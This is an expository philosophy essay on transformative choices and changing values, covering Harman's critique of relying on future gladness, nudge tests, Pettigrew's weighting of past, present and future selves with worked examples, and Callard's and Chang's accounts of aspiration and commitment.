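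Other arguments of the same form look bad. A fourteen-year-old girl thinking of having a baby can predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it. The parents of a deaf baby can predict that if they refuse a cochlear implant, their son will grow into an adult shaped by deafness, and that they will love him and not wish him to be different. Harman thinks neither prediction justifies the choice.

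The later gladness in these cases can be a mistake. Harman imagines a drug that makes a person choose things that seriously harm her while keeping her happy with her choices, and an expedition on which misleading evidence will convince the explorer that she has made an important discovery. But the young mother may not be mistaken about anything. She can admit that things would have gone better overall if she had waited, and still prefer a world that contains the child she loves. Harman thinks this preference is entirely reasonable.

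The bad arguments seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't be in a worse position to judge it then, she should prefer it now.

A parallel principle for beliefs is more plausible. If an art dealer knew that after tomorrow's tests she would reasonably be 90% confident that a painting was a forgery, she should be 90% confident today. Her beliefs aim at the truth on both days, and whether the painting is a forgery does not change overnight. Harman argues that reasonable preferences have no such fixed aim, because they depend partly on whom a person loves. The girl's love for the child will later make her preference reasonable, but she does not love the child yet. A preference can therefore be reasonable afterwards without being reasonable beforehand, so Reflection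 for Desires is false.

Harman also considers a simpler diagnosis of the fault in the girl's reasoning, that she will be glad either way. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child, love him, and be glad she waited. This is the same pattern as in the village example. Harman agrees that this is a fault, since the same reasoning would support both conceiving now and waiting. But she doesn't think it is the whole explanation. People who expect to be glad either way tend to conclude that both options are reasonable, and Harman thinks that conceiving at fourteen is not reasonable.

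Harman also doesn't think a person should choose whatever would make her gladder. In a note, she describes a mother of four who is happy but only just making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the mother and the other four considerably worse off, but if she had it, she couldn't bear the thought of its not existing. If she decides against it, she will be only mildly glad, because prudence doesn't stir people as strongly as love does. She still shouldn't have the fifth child. This is another reason to be wary of the believer's 12. Even if the two scales matched, the higher number might only show that faith arouses stronger feelings than city life.

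Suppose that the woman would be glad of returning if she returned, and would regret staying in the city if she stayed. She would then come to favour returning whatever she did, but Harman suspects that even this might not justify returning. If love can make it reasonable to be glad of a choice that was not for the best, perhaps some reasonable aversion can make a person regret one that was for the best. Harman leaves open whether there are such aversions.

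Harman's positive view is that future gladness is usually evidence about what to do. On the evening of the film, working on the paper really is the better option. This fact explains both why she will be glad and why she should work, so her gladness is a sign that she should. But it is a defeasible reason, meaning that other facts can cancel it. Her partial list of such facts has four entries:

- the gladness would be unreasonable;
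- it would result from misleading evidence;
- it would arise from love for someone, or attachment to them;
- it would arise because the person could no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been.

If a person has one of these facts clearly enough in mind and still relies on her future gladness, she is reasoning badly, but if she doesn't know of it, she may be reasoning well and just be unlucky.

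The fourth entry applies to many of the transformations that interest Paul. Harman's example is joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She imagines that she doesn't mind what others call her laziness and wimpiness, and that she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tough and respectful of authority, and she would come to value both traits. She would then be glad she had joined, but she does not think this is a good reason to join.

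The strength of this evidence probably varies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of recruits for whom joining was good approve of having joined, as do 30% of those for whom it was bad. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that joining was good for a particular recruit should raise it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 on hearing that he approves. If 90% approved in both groups, the credence should stay at 0.5. The vampires' testimony is like this second case, but army recruits sometimes hate the army and say so, which makes a recruit's approval some evidence that joining was good for him.

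Both this calculation and Harman's account assume that there is a fact about whether the change was good, and that this fact doesn't consist in someone's approving of the change. Most people would accept this about the fourteen-year-old. The deafness case is more disputed. Harman claims that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. She acknowledges that this is controversial, but points out that her argument against Reflection for Desires needs only the weaker claim that parents are not required to prefer leaving their baby deaf. In the village case, believers and unbelievers disagree about what the woman should care about. Harman gives her a good reason to set aside the gladness she foresees in either life, but this doesn't settle where she should live.

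### Adaptive preferences

Here, an adaptive preference is a preference for a worse option that a person forms because she cannot have a better one. The usual comparison is with the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Some philosophers explain deaf people's contentment with deafness this way. Harman disagrees because she thinks a deaf adult can reasonably prefer her own life whether or not it is worse to be deaf.

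In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from an earlier point of view and good for her from a later one.

Suppose a family takes a girl out of school at twelve, and she grows up to want only a quiet life at home. By forty, that life may really be better for her than a career, because the experience has made her someone a career would not suit. If she had stayed at school, she would instead have come to value the life her education led to, and at twelve she might have been better off changing in that way. Terlazzo argues that both judgments can be true on any of the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

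The earlier judgment in this example compares two ways of changing, which is the right comparison for children because nobody has the same values at forty as at twelve. It also lets people criticise what the family did without telling the woman that she is wrong about her own life. A government could, without contradiction, leave her alone and keep the next generation of girls in school.

This helps the village woman less. Even if she judges by her earlier point of view, because it is the one she has when she chooses, she still has to compare a life she would value as a believer with one she would value as an unbeliever, and she could not make that comparison before.

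### Nudges and the people they change

The problem is more serious when one party steers another, because the steering may also produce the approval that later seems to justify it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein faced a mild version of this problem in their 2008 book on nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people towards one option without removing the others or making them costly. For example, a cafeteria might list its healthiest dishes first.

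Thaler and Sunstein proposed that such nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, explains that the test limits paternalism but was never meant to avoid it. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which can find a better route than the driver but lets her choose the destination.

Sunstein was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, who had argued that the test either covers only a narrow range of cases or is straightforwardly paternalistic. Sunstein sorts the cases into three categories. In the easiest, people already want what the nudge helps them get. For example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna has always meant to join her university's retirement plan, and is glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically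 and letting them opt out.

Cases in the next category involve self-control. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't until the government puts pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. Sugden agrees that the test works for people like Ted but doubts that many people admit to having such a problem. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some self-control issue. He began the question by telling them that many people believe they have one, which may have raised the figure.

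In the remaining category, the test permits more than one outcome. The system automatically enrols a woman in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she is content with it. She would have been just as content if it had enrolled her in an expensive plan with fuller cover. Gretchen likes the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria, but when her employer moves the salads and fruit to the front, she starts choosing those and likes them a lot. Sunstein admits that it may not be comforting for a nudge to pass the test by altering what people want, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. But he points out that the new layout would still have failed the test if Gretchen had disliked the salad.

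But the health plan and cafeteria cases raise different problems. The woman had no view about health plans until the default gave her one, so the nudge did not override an existing preference, whereas Gretchen already liked what she ate. Transformative choices are usually closer to Gretchen's case, but much more is at stake.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines that he would rather remain childless, but the government nudges him into adopting a child. He bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong result, because the government has pushed him towards an end he did not have, knowing that the push would also change his ends. He observes that the test is essentially a third-person version of the reasoning Harman criticises, with the government reasoning that he will be glad it nudged him.

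Pettigrew's test is whether, after the nudge, the person would approve of it if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no irrational ways of thinking. The answer can depend on what counts as irrational. Suppose a nudge leads someone to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140. If she gives her retired self very little weight, whether she would approve depends on whether this counts as a bias to be removed. Pettigrew adds that the question should be about the nudge as well as the choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. These clarifications are useful, but they don't help with the adoption, because the new father may be well informed, reason perfectly and be grateful for the nudge as well as the child.

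A natural amendment is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. This would forbid the government to nudge Pettigrew into adopting or the woman into returning to her village, but would allow it to nudge her to stay in the city. However, the amendment forbids any nudge the person disapproves of by their present values, so it can entrench bad values just as the present standard does.

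The amended test also gives strange results when the preferences are reversed. Suppose the woman now gives 4 to staying and 10 to returning, but once back in the village would give 12 to staying and 2 to returning. Beforehand she would approve of a nudge to return, but afterwards she would regret it. She would object to a nudge to stay both before and after it, because she would keep her present values and wish she had gone. The amended test therefore forbids both nudges. Pettigrew also rejects the amendment, and replaces the test with one that gives weight to the values of a person's different selves. Designers of AI systems face a related choice when they decide whether to score a system by the preferences its user had at the start or at the end.

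### Whether welfare can settle the matter

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for decisions that involve transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. Pettigrew objected that the test gives the wrong answer. Both objections hold in the original village example. A nudge to return passes the test even though the woman objects to it now, but a nudge to stay also passes, so a government cannot use the test to choose between them.

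Paul and Sunstein explain that the test draws on the liberal political tradition by treating people's own judgments as authoritative. Doing so might respect those judgments, and it might also promote people's welfare if they are uniquely placed to know what makes them better off. Both are good reasons to listen to Luke and Edna, whose judgments do not change. These reasons are harder to apply to the village woman, who judges one way before she moves and the opposite way afterwards.

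Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfare might resolve the indeterminacy. Sunstein had already said in 2017 that welfare is the real goal of nudging and that people's own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. When that test allows several answers, he recommends looking at welfare directly, or finding out what informed people typically select when they have to choose actively. The second method should work quite well for health plans. In the village case, it would show only how many well-informed unbelievers choose to return, and they would be choosing by their present standards.

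Welfare gives a clear answer in some cases where later approval doesn't. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that will clear within three months. A child she conceives before then will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child she conceives afterward will face no such risk. She would love either child and be glad she had it, but she should obviously wait.

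The village case is harder, partly because it is unclear what welfare is. On one common theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. No one can use this theory to choose between the village and the city without first deciding whether her present or later wants should count. Surveys of life satisfaction have the same weakness, since the believer and the unbeliever would each answer by her own standards. Measuring welfare by pleasure, or by a fixed list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, would avoid the problem, at least in principle.

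Even then, the goods in the two lives may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Paul and Sunstein acknowledge that this raises serious questions for their suggestion. The city might give the woman independence and freedom of thought, and the village might give her close company and a settled place in the world. She could know exactly how much of each she would get and still be unable to say which life was better. The two lives need not be equally good, because if they were, an extra £100 a year in the city would make city life better, and it doesn't seem to. A government that wanted to nudge her would have to decide how much company makes up for a loss of independence, and the believer and the unbeliever would probably disagree about that too.

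## Weighing the values of past, present and future selves

If neither the present nor the later standard should decide such a choice alone, a person could give some weight to both. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) develops this idea into a theory of rational choice. Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that time with a child might come to matter more to him than time with his friends.

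Pettigrew suggests treating a person as a group of selves, one for each time in her life. The self who makes a decision makes it for the whole group. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short statement of the view, he says that his present self received the power to decide from an earlier self and will soon pass it on to the next. The present self should therefore take account of what the other selves value, as a government should when its citizens disagree.

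### The calculation

Pettigrew distinguishes local utilities from global ones. A person's local utilities measure how much she values each outcome at a particular time. The village woman's local utilities are now 10 for staying in the city and 4 for returning, and as a believer they would be 2 and 12. Her global utilities are the ones she should use to make the decision, and she finds them by averaging the local ones. She would proceed as follows:

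1. For each option, she lists the ways her life could turn out, describing each as a complete history that includes the selves she would have in it.
2. She uses her present credences to judge how probable each history is if she takes that option.
3. She works out how much each self in a history would value that history as a whole, multiplies each figure by the weight she gives that self, and adds the results.
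4. She multiplies each history's total by its probability, adds these up, and chooses the option with the highest result.

In symbols:

V(a) = Σ_z Cr(z|a) Σ_t α_t u_t(az)

V(a) is the overall value of option a, z is a way the world could turn out, and az is the complete history in which she takes option a and the world turns out that way. Cr(z|a) is her present credence in z on the supposition that she takes a. For each time t at which she exists in that history, u_t(az) is the utility that her self at t gives to the whole history, and α_t is that self's weight. The weights within a history add up to 1. The inner Σ adds across selves, and the outer Σ adds across possible histories.

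The village woman knows how both of her options will turn out, so she needs only the inner sum. Let α be the weight of her present self and 1 − α the weight of her later self, leaving out her past selves for now. Staying scores 10, because both selves value it at 10. Returning scores 4α + 12(1 − α) = 12 − 8α, which is more than 10 only if α is below 0.25. She should return only if she gives the believer more than three times as much weight as she gives her present self. With equal weights, returning scores 8, so she should stay.

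If she were less sure of the outcome, she would need the outer sum as well. Suppose she thinks that, if she returned, there is a 0.3 probability that she would never recover her faith and would go on valuing village life at 4. With equal weights, returning would then score 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8.

Doubling the believer's utilities gives 4 for staying and 24 for returning. Like halving, this leaves the believer's preferences unchanged, but returning now scores 4α + 24(1 − α) = 24 − 20α, which is more than 10 whenever α is below 0.7. With equal weights it scores 14, so the woman should go, although nothing about her or the village has changed. She therefore can't use the rule until she knows how the believer's units compare with her own.

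### Why he averages utilities but not credences

A simpler method would be to combine the selves' rankings of the options, as an election does. Pettigrew objects that rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. He imagines two groups of three voters choosing between options a and b. In both groups, the first and third voters prefer a and the second prefers b, so a method that uses only rankings must treat the groups alike. But the average scores are 7 for a and 3 for b in one group, and 4 for a and 6 for b in the other.

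Pettigrew also rejects averaging the selves' overall verdicts on each option, because people can agree on a verdict for different reasons. In one example, two historians work in separate archives. A controversial theory is certainly true if each archive contains a particular document. Each historian has found one of the documents but doubts that the other historian has found theirs, so both think the theory improbable. Their average opinion would also be that it is improbable, although their combined evidence proves it. He concludes that one should combine people's reasons before working out a verdict.

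The reasons for a choice are the chooser's utilities and credences. Pettigrew averages the utilities of past, present and future selves but uses only the present self's credences. Harman drew much the same contrast between beliefs, which aim at the truth, and preferences. A person can treat her expected future beliefs as evidence now, and can ignore them if they will be irrational. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be confident he is floating in outer space, but this gives him no reason to believe it now. Someone who decides for a group is not unfair to anyone if she relies on her own best-informed credences, but she would be unfair if she used only her own values.

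Values are hard to separate from credences in the village case, because faith involves both. Suppose the believer is 80% confident that God exists, and assigns a devout life a utility of 14 if God exists and 4 if not. The believer's 12 is then 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4. If the woman's present credence in God is only 0.1, under Pettigrew's rule she must combine the believer's utilities with that credence, which gives 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 4 = 5. Returning would then score lower than staying, whatever weights she chose. The original calculation works only if the believer's 12 reflects what the woman would come to care about, such as ritual and close company, and not what she would come to believe about God.

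Keeping one set of credences also helps with a problem that the philosopher Matthias Hild found in averaging credences and utilities separately. The resulting decision can depend on how finely the outcomes are described. In Pettigrew's illustration, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, and both give staying at home a utility of 0. Maura would give the film 3 if it is a biopic and −5 if it is a political drama, and Noni would do the reverse. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind she likes, so each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from seeing it, and the pair should go. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds get −1, and they should stay at home.

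If the two had the same credences, the film would score −1 on either description. But even with one set of credences, Pettigrew's rule can give different answers at different levels of detail. In his later work on nudges, he responds that one level is privileged, which is why the rule applies to complete histories.

### Three rival solutions

Pettigrew considers three other ways of dealing with changing values. According to the first, people's deepest values never really change. He prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, but all week he values the pleasure of eating. So if a friend offers on Monday to bring him ice cream on Friday, he should ask for chocolate. Pettigrew's brother once joked that he wouldn't learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it, although by then he would no longer hate it.

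Pettigrew accepts this account of ice cream and broccoli. Extending it to the village woman would require saying that she always values living in a way she approves of at the time. Each year of her life would then count by how well it suited the self living through it, and she should return, because 12 is more than 10. Pettigrew objects that this ignores her present values. On this view, she should accept any change, however drastic, that left her better satisfied by her new standards, and it is hard to see how someone willing to do that could value anything very much.

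The view also handles long projects badly. Pettigrew imagines a woman who very much wants to have written a novel but doesn't much value writing one. She expects to stop caring about having written it once the book is finished. She would never have what she wanted at the time she wanted it, so the view counts against her writing the book. Yet it seems rational for her to work towards something she now values.

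Another solution appeals to preferences about preferences. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness above everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, as his friend Gail does. If he spends more time with Gail, his values will move towards hers, and his wish to change gives him a reason to spend that time with her. Ullmann-Margalit proposed a similar solution.

But the wish may change along with the values. The village woman may be glad to be an unbeliever now and glad to be a believer later, so she would also have to choose between two higher-order preferences. Pettigrew also doubts that higher-order preferences deserve priority. If someone enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Virginia Woolf, he could remove the conflict by changing his viewing habits or by giving up the snobbish wish.

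The third rival view is that there is one correct utility function, and that changes in people's values are changes in their opinions about it. Pettigrew illustrates this with Effie, who is twenty and thinks it equally likely that an army career is worth 9 or 1. By thirty she will be 90% confident of one figure or the other, so she will value the career at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She thinks these two outcomes are equally likely, and their average is 5, which is also the value she gives the career now. Her present and later standards therefore don't conflict.

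This works for Effie because she can treat her later opinion as better informed than her present one. Pettigrew credits Briggs with showing that deferring in this way follows from the probability calculus if a person is certain that she will form her later credences by updating her present ones on new evidence. A woman who expects village life to restore her faith might reasonably doubt that it will do so by giving her evidence.

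Pettigrew's main objection is that the view requires too many objective facts about value. Most people agree that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratched finger, but the view also requires a fact about whether playing in a band is better than studying physics, and by exactly how much. It would be surprising if there were also a correct answer to how much independence is worth relative to close company, and the village woman would need to know that answer.

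### How much weight each self should get

The formula doesn't set the weights. In his paper on nudges, Pettigrew argues that a person has a duty to give each of her selves at least some weight, because she is choosing for all of them. Other considerations can cancel this duty. For example, a man who now finds eating meat morally abhorrent can ignore his past self's wish to eat it. A past self whose sacrifices benefit the present self may be owed considerable weight, and so may a future self whom the choice will affect more than the others.

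Beyond these duties, Pettigrew leaves people free to set the weights. They can weight all their selves equally, or give more weight to the selves they identify with, as people often favour their family and friends over strangers. Many people would give most weight to their present self and less to future selves whose memories and values are very different from their present ones.

Giving weight to a past self may seem odd, since that self will never know what happened. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their new band and a university offers her a place. Few people would tell her to join the band for the sake of her younger self. Pettigrew's rule doesn't require this either, since she could give that self a very small weight.

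However, even a small weight for a past self can change the result in a close case. The village woman was devout as a girl. Suppose the girl gave 2 to life in the city and 12 to life in the village, and the woman gives her a weight of 0.2, with 0.4 each for her present and later selves. Staying in the city then scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4, and returning to the village scores 0.2 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.8. Returning now scores higher, although it scored lower when she divided the weight equally between her present and later selves.

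### Comparing the utilities of different selves

These scores are meaningful only if the selves' utilities are on the same scale. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought nobody could guarantee this for different people, so he worked with rankings. Pettigrew thinks it is possible for the selves of one person.

One method he considers, the Zero-One Rule, gives each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. If staying and returning were the only outcomes, the woman would now give staying 1 and returning 0, and the believer would do the reverse. Returning would then score 1 − α overall and staying would score 1, so she should stay unless she gave her present self no weight. But the rule treats a self who barely cares which option she gets the same as one who cares desperately. It therefore loses the information about strength of preference that Pettigrew avoided rankings in order to keep.

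A more promising approach is to look for things the change does not affect. Pettigrew considers several versions, in which the two selves' scales share fixed points or intervals. Suppose recovering her faith would not affect how much the woman minds back pain. If a year without back pain is 3 points better than a year with it on her present scale, but only 1.5 points better on the believer's, the believer's units are twice as large. Doubling the believer's numbers would convert them to the woman's units, and the threshold for returning would be 0.7 instead of 0.25.

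Matching an interval in this way fixes the size of the units but not the zero point. The zero point matters because the believer exists only if the woman returns. Adding 5 to both of the believer's original utilities would leave her preferences unchanged, but returning would score 4α + 17(1 − α), and the threshold would rise from 0.25 to about 0.54. So the woman also needs at least one outcome that both selves consider equally good. Such outcomes may be hard to find after a deep enough change. A believer might see pain as a trial with a purpose, and might not fear death as she once did.

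Briggs (2015) argues that the old problem of comparing different people's well-being also arises within one life when an experience changes what someone prefers. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) examines a response to the old problem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. The response uses extended preferences, which are roughly preferences over situations whose descriptions include what the people in them prefer. The village woman might compare living in the village and having a believer's preferences to living in the city and having an unbeliever's. If she could rank such situations, she might not need to match two scales.

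Greaves and Lederman think that extended preferences make more sense than others have supposed, but still don't find them a promising way to compare well-being. The woman's case raises a further difficulty, because she would make the comparison as an unbeliever and might make it differently once she believed again. Extended preferences would then have the same weakness as Giang's preferences about preferences.

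### Objections to the averaging rule

Some decision theorists would say that nobody needs global utilities. Villiger reports the view that standard decision theory uses only a person's current preferences, so a transformative choice is just a choice under a lot of uncertainty. On this view, if the woman cares about the believer, her current preferences already reflect this. Pettigrew replies that utilities represent real states of mind, and that what a person values at a time is different from how much consideration she should give to her other selves. The disagreement may be partly verbal, because a woman who uses only her current preferences must still decide how much to care about the believer, which is very close to choosing a weight.

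Paul's views about authenticity suggest a different complaint, that the rule turns a person's future selves into third parties. As Villiger explains, Paul thinks an authentic chooser imagines from the inside what each outcome would be like for her. Under Pettigrew's rule, the woman could treat the believer much like a neighbour affected by her decision. She would find out what the believer wanted and give this some weight, but never think of the believer's life as one she herself would live.

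Pettigrew accepts much of the comparison. He points out that people who criticise someone for not saving for old age often call her selfish, as if she had neglected somebody else. The rule also doesn't stop the woman from imagining the believer's life from the inside, which may help her estimate the believer's utilities. But the comparison with a neighbour is misleading in one respect, because the neighbour will exist whatever the woman decides, while the believer will exist only if she returns.

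The same feature can make the rule recommend an option that none of a person's selves prefers. In another adoption case, Pettigrew imagines that he values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120, and would keep these values if he remained childless. If he adopted, he would value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. All of his selves prefer parenthood. But if his present self has three times the weight of his future self, parenthood scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, while childlessness scores 120. Pettigrew thinks this is the right answer, because he would be better off with a slight regret than with a life he hardly valued.

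This seems right if the 12 represents real misery. But a person's numbers can also fall because their standards have risen. Pettigrew describes a would-be novelist, Cheragh, who knows that writing her book would raise her literary standards until the book no longer met them. A father might likewise rate every possible life lower than before without being any worse off. To know which has happened, he would again need a way to compare the two scales.

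The weights can change too. Suppose the village woman always gives four-fifths of the weight to her current self. Before she moves, returning scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so she should stay. If she moved anyway, she would later give four-fifths of the weight to the believer, and returning would score 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.4, against 10 for having stayed. Her global utilities would then conflict as her local ones did. Pettigrew answers that someone who chooses on behalf of other people must give their values some weight, but doesn't have to adopt the weights they would use in her place. This explains how she can decide now, but the two standards still conflict, and the believer could defend herself by saying that she was following the same rule.

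Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, praises the book but doubts that it gives much practical guidance. Her main example is Pettigrew's Fernando, who must decide now whether to commit a tenth of his future pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money. Burri points out that Pettigrew's formula can support either choice, since it requires only that the weights given to Fernando's past, present and future selves add up to one.

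Pettigrew says that some weights are more reasonable than others, and that Fernando can favour his present self because he is more closely connected to it. Burri replies with the example of Fernanda, who wants portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, although it seems at least reasonable for her to give more weight to her morally better later self. Pettigrew could add moral quality to the considerations that affect the weights, but Burri's point is that there are many such considerations and he can't say how to combine them all. She recommends his book anyway, because she doubts that any work of decision theory could do much better.

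Her criticism is fair, but the formula is still somewhat useful. If the village woman's original figures are on a common scale, she learns that she should return only if she gives the believer more than three-quarters of the weight. She may find it easier to judge whether that weighting is reasonable than to judge the whole choice.

### A different test for nudges

Pettigrew uses the same idea to replace Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test, which a nudge can pass by changing what the person wants. On Pettigrew's test, a nudge is legitimate only if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after it happens.

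He applies this to the government that nudges him into adopting a child. Before the nudge, he gives childlessness a value of 12 and parenthood 8, and he would keep these values if he remained childless. As a father, he would give childlessness 4 and parenthood 128. If he gives his present self three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, and childlessness scores 12. If he later gives three-quarters of the weight to himself as a father, parenthood scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 8 = 98, and childlessness still scores 12, so the nudge passes both times.

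This is surprising, because Pettigrew had used the same kind of nudge to show that Thaler and Sunstein's test was too permissive. He can reply that his test requires more than the father's gratitude, since the childless man must already give his future self enough weight to favour adoption. With these numbers, though, the nudge would fail beforehand only if he gave his present self more than about 97% of the weight. This result depends mostly on the father's score of 128 for parenthood. If he gave parenthood 20, which is still five times what he gave childlessness, parenthood would score only 11 beforehand and the nudge would fail. A government would need to be confident about the scale before it relied on such a result.

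The government would also need to know how much weight people give to their past, present and future selves. Pettigrew suggests that officials could learn this from what people say and from their past choices. If a man says that he doesn't recognise himself in the father he would become, he probably gives that father little weight. Many people have never set any weights, and Pettigrew would allow the nudge for them only if there were strong evidence that they would set weights that favoured it both before and after. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he compares to party political propaganda in schools. He admits that this knowledge is hard to get, and it may be especially hard to get about someone who has spent ten years trying to decide whether to adopt.

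## Acquiring new values by effort, commitment or small steps

Two men might become fathers with the same values, one after years of preparing to adopt and the other after a government nudge. If they also started with the same values and gave the same weights to their earlier and later selves, Pettigrew's averaging rule would give both men the same scores. Some philosophers think it also matters how each man came to care about being a father, which the rule leaves out.

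### Working towards a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the process of working to care about something new "aspiration". A review of her book *Aspiration* in *The Philosophical Quarterly* describes Gina, a college student considering a music appreciation course. Gina doesn't much value classical music, but she has glimpsed something in it and is dissatisfied with how little she cares. She hopes the course will give her whatever she is missing, though she can't say what that is, because if she could, she would already value it.

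If Gina had enrolled only to get a good grade, her reason would be clear, but it would lapse when the course ended. The best reason to listen to music is the value of the music, which she can't yet appreciate. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that no familiar kind of reason can explain a pursuit like Gina's, and introduces the proleptic reason. A person who acts on a proleptic reason knows that her appreciation of a value is defective and feels a need to improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes proleptic reasons as provisional, and gives the example of someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur. It can be rational for her to begin even though she has no idea what she is supposed to notice in her first sips.

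If Callard is right, a person can rationally work towards a life without first knowing what it would be like to live it. She also draws on this view to criticize Paul's suggestion that people choose transformative experiences for revelation, that is, to discover what they are like. Callard points out that if discovery is valuable for its own sake, nothing makes one discovery worth more than another. Aspiration can give someone a reason to prefer a doctor's life to a soldier's, because an aspiring doctor has at least a dim idea of what is good about medicine and may see nothing comparable in soldiering.

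*Aspiration*, another review of the book, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that Callard also rejects the common view that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the transformation runs its own course. The music student is still at work long after she enrols, for instance when she struggles to stay awake. Callard thinks parenthood is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she points out that prospective parents often think hard about the decision and learn all they can about having children, so the moment when a couple says "let's go for it" is one point in a longer process.

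This describes Pettigrew well, since he spent over a decade thinking about adoption, but it fits a couple surprised by a pregnancy less well. A long process can also include an irreversible step. A couple can change their minds after two years of reading about babies, but not after the birth.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a more hostile review, objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire for their pursuits, only an intellectual respect for them. People usually come to love music by enjoying some of it. If Gina had enjoyed one slow movement, ordinary curiosity might explain why she enrolled, without any new kind of reason. Callard could answer that enjoying one movement is a reason to hear it again, but not obviously a reason to become someone who can follow a whole symphony. Still, aspiration looks less distinct from curiosity than she needs it to be.

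Callard's account helps the village woman only if she already feels that something is missing. If she is content without her faith, she has no proleptic reason to go back to the village. But perhaps she sometimes envies her sister's faith and suspects that she dismissed it too quickly. On Callard's view, those doubts could give her a reason to return, even though her figures of 10 for the city and 4 for the village don't show that she doubts the 4.

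### Aspirations that come from someone else

Few people begin to aspire without outside help. One of Callard's examples is Plato's Alcibiades, who is torn between a political career and the wisdom he hopes to gain from Socrates. He wants this wisdom largely because Socrates has shown him how little he knows.

A less friendly group could use the same method. Suppose members of a religious sect befriend a lonely student. They spend a few warm evenings with her, hint that they understand something she isn't ready for, and let her feel ashamed of her shallowness. She now dimly grasps what seems to be a value, feels that she falls short, and works hard to improve. As far as she can tell, she is in the same position as Gina.

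Callard could say that Gina has glimpsed a real value and the recruit has not. This may be true, but it depends on which values are real, so people who disagree about the sect will disagree about whether the recruit is aspiring. It may be more useful to ask whether the other party's influence would still work if it were explained honestly. A music teacher can tell Gina exactly how she hopes the course will change her, and Gina can decide in the sixth week that music isn't for her. The sect's method depends on the recruit not knowing why her new friends are so friendly.

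This test works less well when nobody intends the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Morton's argument that students may enter an elite university with no wish to preserve the elite's position, and leave as members of the elite with interests to protect. A student who aspired only to understand economics may acquire that value by her own effort, but acquire other values along with it that she never aimed at.

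### Committing when the reasons run out

In *Transformative Choices*, Ruth Chang (2015) distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that transform the chooser directly, and her account gives the main role to the second kind. Mike May's choice to have an operation that partially restored his sight after 43 years of blindness was of the first kind, because living with sight changed him. A pill that scrambled his brain would also have been a transforming event. To illustrate the second kind, Chang imagines a Hollywood plastic surgeon who chooses to give up her wealth and volunteer in a war zone. The choice itself may change who she is before she treats anyone there.

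Chang thinks transforming events pose no special problem for theories of rational choice. A woman deciding whether to have a child can choose by her present preferences after considering how they might change. Learning that she might be ecstatic as a mother could make her more willing to take the risk, and learning that she might be miserable but deluded could put her off. The standard is still her present preferences, though well informed, so it can still entrench bad values.

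Chang's more original claim is that choosing something can create a reason to choose it, within limits. Most theories assume that it can't. If it could, a mafioso could give himself a reason to shoot his enemy's kneecaps simply by choosing to do it, an example Chang takes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. She calls a reason "given" if it depends on something other than the person's will, such as the fact that a toy would make a child happy. Reasons created by choice can decide the matter only when given reasons don't settle it.

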